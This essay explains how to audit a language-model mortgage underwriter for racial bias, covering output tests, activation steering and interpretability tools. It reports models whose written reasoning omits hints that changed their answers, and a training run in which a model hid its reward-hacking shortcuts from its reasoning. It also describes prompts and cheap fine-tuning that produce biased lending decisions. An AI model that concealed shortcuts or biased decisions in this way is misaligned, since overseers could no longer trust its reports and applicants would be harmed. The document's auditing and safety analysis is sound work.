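An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions and still give the wrong cause. Anyone with a copy of the model can also look at the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see the effect. Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England did this in May 2026 with mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

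### Equal approval rates

They generated 1,500 pairs of short applications. Both applications in a pair have the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one has a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. The names come from two lists of 15. No application states the applicant's race, so the model might also react to something else the names suggest, such as social class.

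The main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. It could answer only A (approve) or B (deny). It approved application i if the margin, M_i = logit_A − logit_B, was above zero, and denied it otherwise.

Above a credit score of about 600, both the approval rate and the average margin rose with the score, as the monotonicity rule requires. This check matters because a model could favour the letter A for reasons unrelated to credit. The version of Gemma that Google had not yet trained to follow instructions did this and approved every applicant.

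Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. These counts give a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The average margins did not differ significantly either. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B also treated the two groups alike.

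### Finding the difference inside the model

Gemma processes a text in 48 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer updates. The most useful activation to study is the last token's, which can contain information from the whole application and which the model uses to compute its answer.

Tripathy and Buckmann recorded this activation after every layer. Within each pair, they subtracted the white-name activation from the Black-name one, then averaged the results. For layer l and N pairs,

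μ_l = (1/N) × Σ (h_i,Black − h_i,white).

The credit information cancels because it is the same in both applications, and averaging removes most of what is specific to individual names. This leaves the typical difference between the two groups of names. The difference was much smaller when the researchers repeated the calculation with two names from the same racial group, so changing the name does not fully explain the difference between the groups.

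The length of μ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and suppresses it at the end as a kind of fail-safe. By their own figures, however, the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation both at layer 24, where the growth begins, and at layer 46, where it peaks, so much of the growth may come from activations getting larger. The drop at the end may come from the rescaling that Gemma applies to every activation before it computes the logits. If the last layer were removing the difference, paired activations should also become more alike there, but they became slightly less alike.

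### Pushing the activation towards the other group

Information inside a model may have no effect on its answers. To test for an effect, the researchers used steering, which means altering an activation partway through the computation and letting the remaining layers run as usual. They replaced h with

h + d × α × μ,

where d is +1 to push towards the Black names and −1 to push towards the white ones. The strength α went up to 40. At α = 1, the push is as large as the average difference between the two groups of names, so the strongest push was 40 times the natural difference.

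They applied this to 100 pairs, of which Gemma had approved 32 applications with white names and 31 with Black names.

| Original decision | Push | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White name, approved | Towards Black names | Nearly all became denials at α = 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black name, approved | Towards white names | Far fewer became denials |
| White name, denied | Towards Black names | Few became approvals |
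| Black name, denied | Towards white names | Few became approvals |

The first two rows are the most informative. Both start from approvals and use pushes of equal length in opposite directions, so general disruption of the model cannot explain why only one push caused so many denials. The last two rows are harder to interpret because Gemma denied about two-thirds of the applications. If it denied most of those by a wide margin, they would have been hard to flip with a push in any direction. Comparing approved and denied applications with margins of similar size would have settled this.

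Qwen showed the opposite asymmetry, with pushes mostly changing decisions for Black names, so the direction of the asymmetry does not generalize across language models. Steering did not work on Llama. At the layers where pushing had an effect, the answers A and B together received less than half of the probability, so the push had broken the model's ability to answer the question.

Steering Gemma's later layers had little effect, even though the difference was largest there. To test whether the late difference was noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took it from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. With the difference from layer 46, a strength of 10 was enough to turn all 32 approvals into denials. They conclude that the late difference still carries a signal that matters for decisions, and a stronger one than layer 24's own difference. But the late difference is a much longer vector, so adding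 it at the same strength changes the activations more. In the placebo test, differences between names from the same group flipped few decisions, but those vectors were shorter, so they also changed the activations less. Scaling every vector to the same length would make both comparisons fair.

### Present in the model, or the cause of one decision

Equal approval rates and near-total reversals can coexist, as an invented example shows. Suppose that replacing a white name with a Black one lowers the margin by 0.05. An applicant with a margin of 1.50 drops to 1.45 and still gets the mortgage. If the effect grows in proportion, a push of 40 times the natural size lowers the margin by 2.00, from 1.50 to −0.50, and the model denies the application. The experiment has then shown that the difference between names can change this decision, but not that it did. At its natural size, the difference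 would reverse only approvals with a margin below 0.05.

Finding the information in the model's activations proves even less. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict some fact about the text the model was given. If a probe correctly predicted the racial group associated with every name, that would show that the activations contain this information, but the model might not use it in the mortgage decision.

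To learn whether the name caused one refusal, an auditor has to rerun that application with a different name and everything else unchanged. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, but race may not be the reason. The auditor could run the same application under all 30 names. If 14 of the 15 white names lead to approval but only 2 of the 15 Black names do, the likely cause is race or something else the names suggest. If the counts are 8 and 7, the application is so close to the decision boundary that almost any change of name could change the result.

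Someone with access to the activations can also rerun the refused application with the value along μ's direction replaced by the value from its matching application, without amplifying it. If the model now approves the application, the name affected the decision through that part of the model's activity.

### What an audit of outputs would have missed

An auditor who tested Gemma with the original prompt would have found no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann then had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, repeatedly rewrite the underwriting instructions to lower approvals for Black names while keeping approvals for white names steady. They ran this search four times and tested the best prompt from each run on 500 new pairs.

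| What the new prompt told Gemma to consider | White names approved | Black names approved |
|---|---|---|
| Social credibility, judged partly by name and region | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| Whether name and location fit the area's typical homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| Professional pedigree and residential background | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the applicant seems familiar and dependable | 19.6% | 17.8% |

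None of these prompts mentions race, and Gemma refused when the researchers told it outright to deny Black applicants. But the two prompts with the largest gaps do tell Gemma to judge people by their names. The prompt closest to ordinary vague management language produced a gap of only 1.8 points.

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing outputs is not enough. These results support the narrower conclusion that an output audit applies only to the prompts tested. An output audit of the rewritten prompts would have caught the large gaps, but a lender that adds a line about "fit with the neighbourhood" has to repeat the audit.

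They also retrained 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs, for less than a dollar, and produced a model that consistently favoured white names. This shows how easily someone can undo a model's fairness. It is weaker evidence about bias that was already there, because the training directly rewarded denials for Black names, and any model that can tell the names apart could probably learn to make them.

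An auditor who examines a model's internal activity can still miss the problem. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into thousands of features that people can try to label. None of the features that responded to the names was obviously related to race. An auditor using only this tool would have found nothing, even though steering had worked.

Tripathy and Buckmann treat racial information inside a model as a vulnerability, even if it does not change the model's decisions. They suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such differences to the model's internal activity at sensitive layers does not systematically alter outcomes. They set no maximum strength for this test, and many harmless models might fail at 40 times the natural difference. They also accept that the information may have legitimate uses. For example, a model that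 investigates complaints of discrimination needs information about what a name can suggest. If an applicant would have received the same decision under any name, it is hard to say how they were wronged. The information is better treated as a hazard than a defect, and it calls for wider testing before the lender changes the prompt or the model. The lender can also remove the name before the model processes the application, although the county might still indicate race.

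### What written reasoning leaves out

Gemma answered with a single letter, so it produced no written reasoning to compare with its activations. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, and a lender could keep that text as a record of the decision.

Researchers can check such a record by asking the model a question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the model should mention it in its reasoning. Anthropic ran this test for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match the hint, it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

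*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints, and the same model did far better. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes said yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened up to 13% of the time for some production models, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. The two results are compatible because Anthropic looked only at answers that a hint had changed, while the other test detects unfaithful reasoning only when a model contradicts itself, which good models seldom do. For a refused applicant, the hint test is closer to the question that matters, which is how often the record names a factor that did change the answer.

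Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (earning a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

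If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those the model discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse. This was a small run and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

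An omission isn't necessarily deliberate. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control the content of their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, with much stronger control.

Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In OpenAI research described by Naru News, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. If a lender's model writes that an applicant's postcode is a concern, the auditor knows to test whether the postcode affects the decision. The auditor should run that test even if the reasoning never mentions the postcode.

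Models' written reasoning may also be becoming a less complete record of how they reach decisions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months.

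### Translating activations into text

One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction closely matches the original, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The trained versions reproduced 60% to 80% of the variation in the test activations.

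Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They confirmed the cause from the training data rather than relying on the descriptions.

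The researchers also used the descriptions to change Claude's output. Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. The rhyme changed to match about half the time. This is better evidence than the description alone, because it shows that what the description mentioned could affect what Claude wrote.

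The descriptions often contain false details, such as a king the text never mentions. They usually get the theme right, and claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims did not fall during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest that this is because a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

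*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a similar argument with a thought experiment. If the first model always wrote "house" where it should write "loan", and the second learned to read "house" as "loan", the reconstruction would be just as good, but the text would mislead a human reader. A high reconstruction score therefore cannot show that the text means what it seems to mean.

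Denamganaï then tested whether the descriptions help a reader tell a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. The reader was a language model, scored on a scale from 0% (its result with mismatched evidence) to 100% (a perfect ranking). With the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen 2.5 7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Secret codes of the house-and-loan kind did not explain the low scores.

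In a second experiment, Denamganaï planted hints in multiple-choice questions and reran each question without the hint to establish whether the hint had caused the answer. A probe could detect from the activation whether it had, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Similarly, a description of a refused mortgage application could leave out the applicant's name even if the name had caused the refusal and a probe could detect this.

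Activation oracles, a related tool, answer an auditor's specific questions about an activation, but they can miss things too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words. The answers also come without a measure of confidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to hold a secret word. When the auditor could list the possible answers in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. A mortgage auditor could do this with a list of suspected reasons, such as income, credit score, county and name, but it would not reveal a reason missing from the list.

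Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In a mortgage audit, they would be most useful for choosing which names, facts or phrases to change in the next test.

### What access an auditor needs

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does changing the name change decisions? | Permission to send many applications with the lender's exact prompt and model version |
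| How close were those decisions? | The logits for A and B |
| Does the model hold information about race, and can it move a decision? | The model's parameters, or a provider that records and alters activations on the auditor's instructions |
| How easily could retraining make the model biased? | A copy that the auditor may retrain |
| Where did a bias come from? | Usually the training data as well |

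Tripathy and Buckmann could run all their tests because they used open models. A lender that rents a closed model can give its auditor the first kind of access and perhaps the second, but the developer keeps the activations.

Outsiders who examine AI developers have often had little access as well. In October 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers have to take the underlying evidence on trust. Anthropic has since announced a plan to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams (*Measurements for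 understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

That plan concerns the developer's safety practices, not a bank's refusals. A financial regulator that wanted to repeat the mortgage study on a closed model would need a separate agreement requiring the developer to run the regulator's applications, apply the interventions the regulator specifies and return the raw results. The regulator should choose the applications and the strength of each intervention, because a developer that chose them could make almost any model pass.
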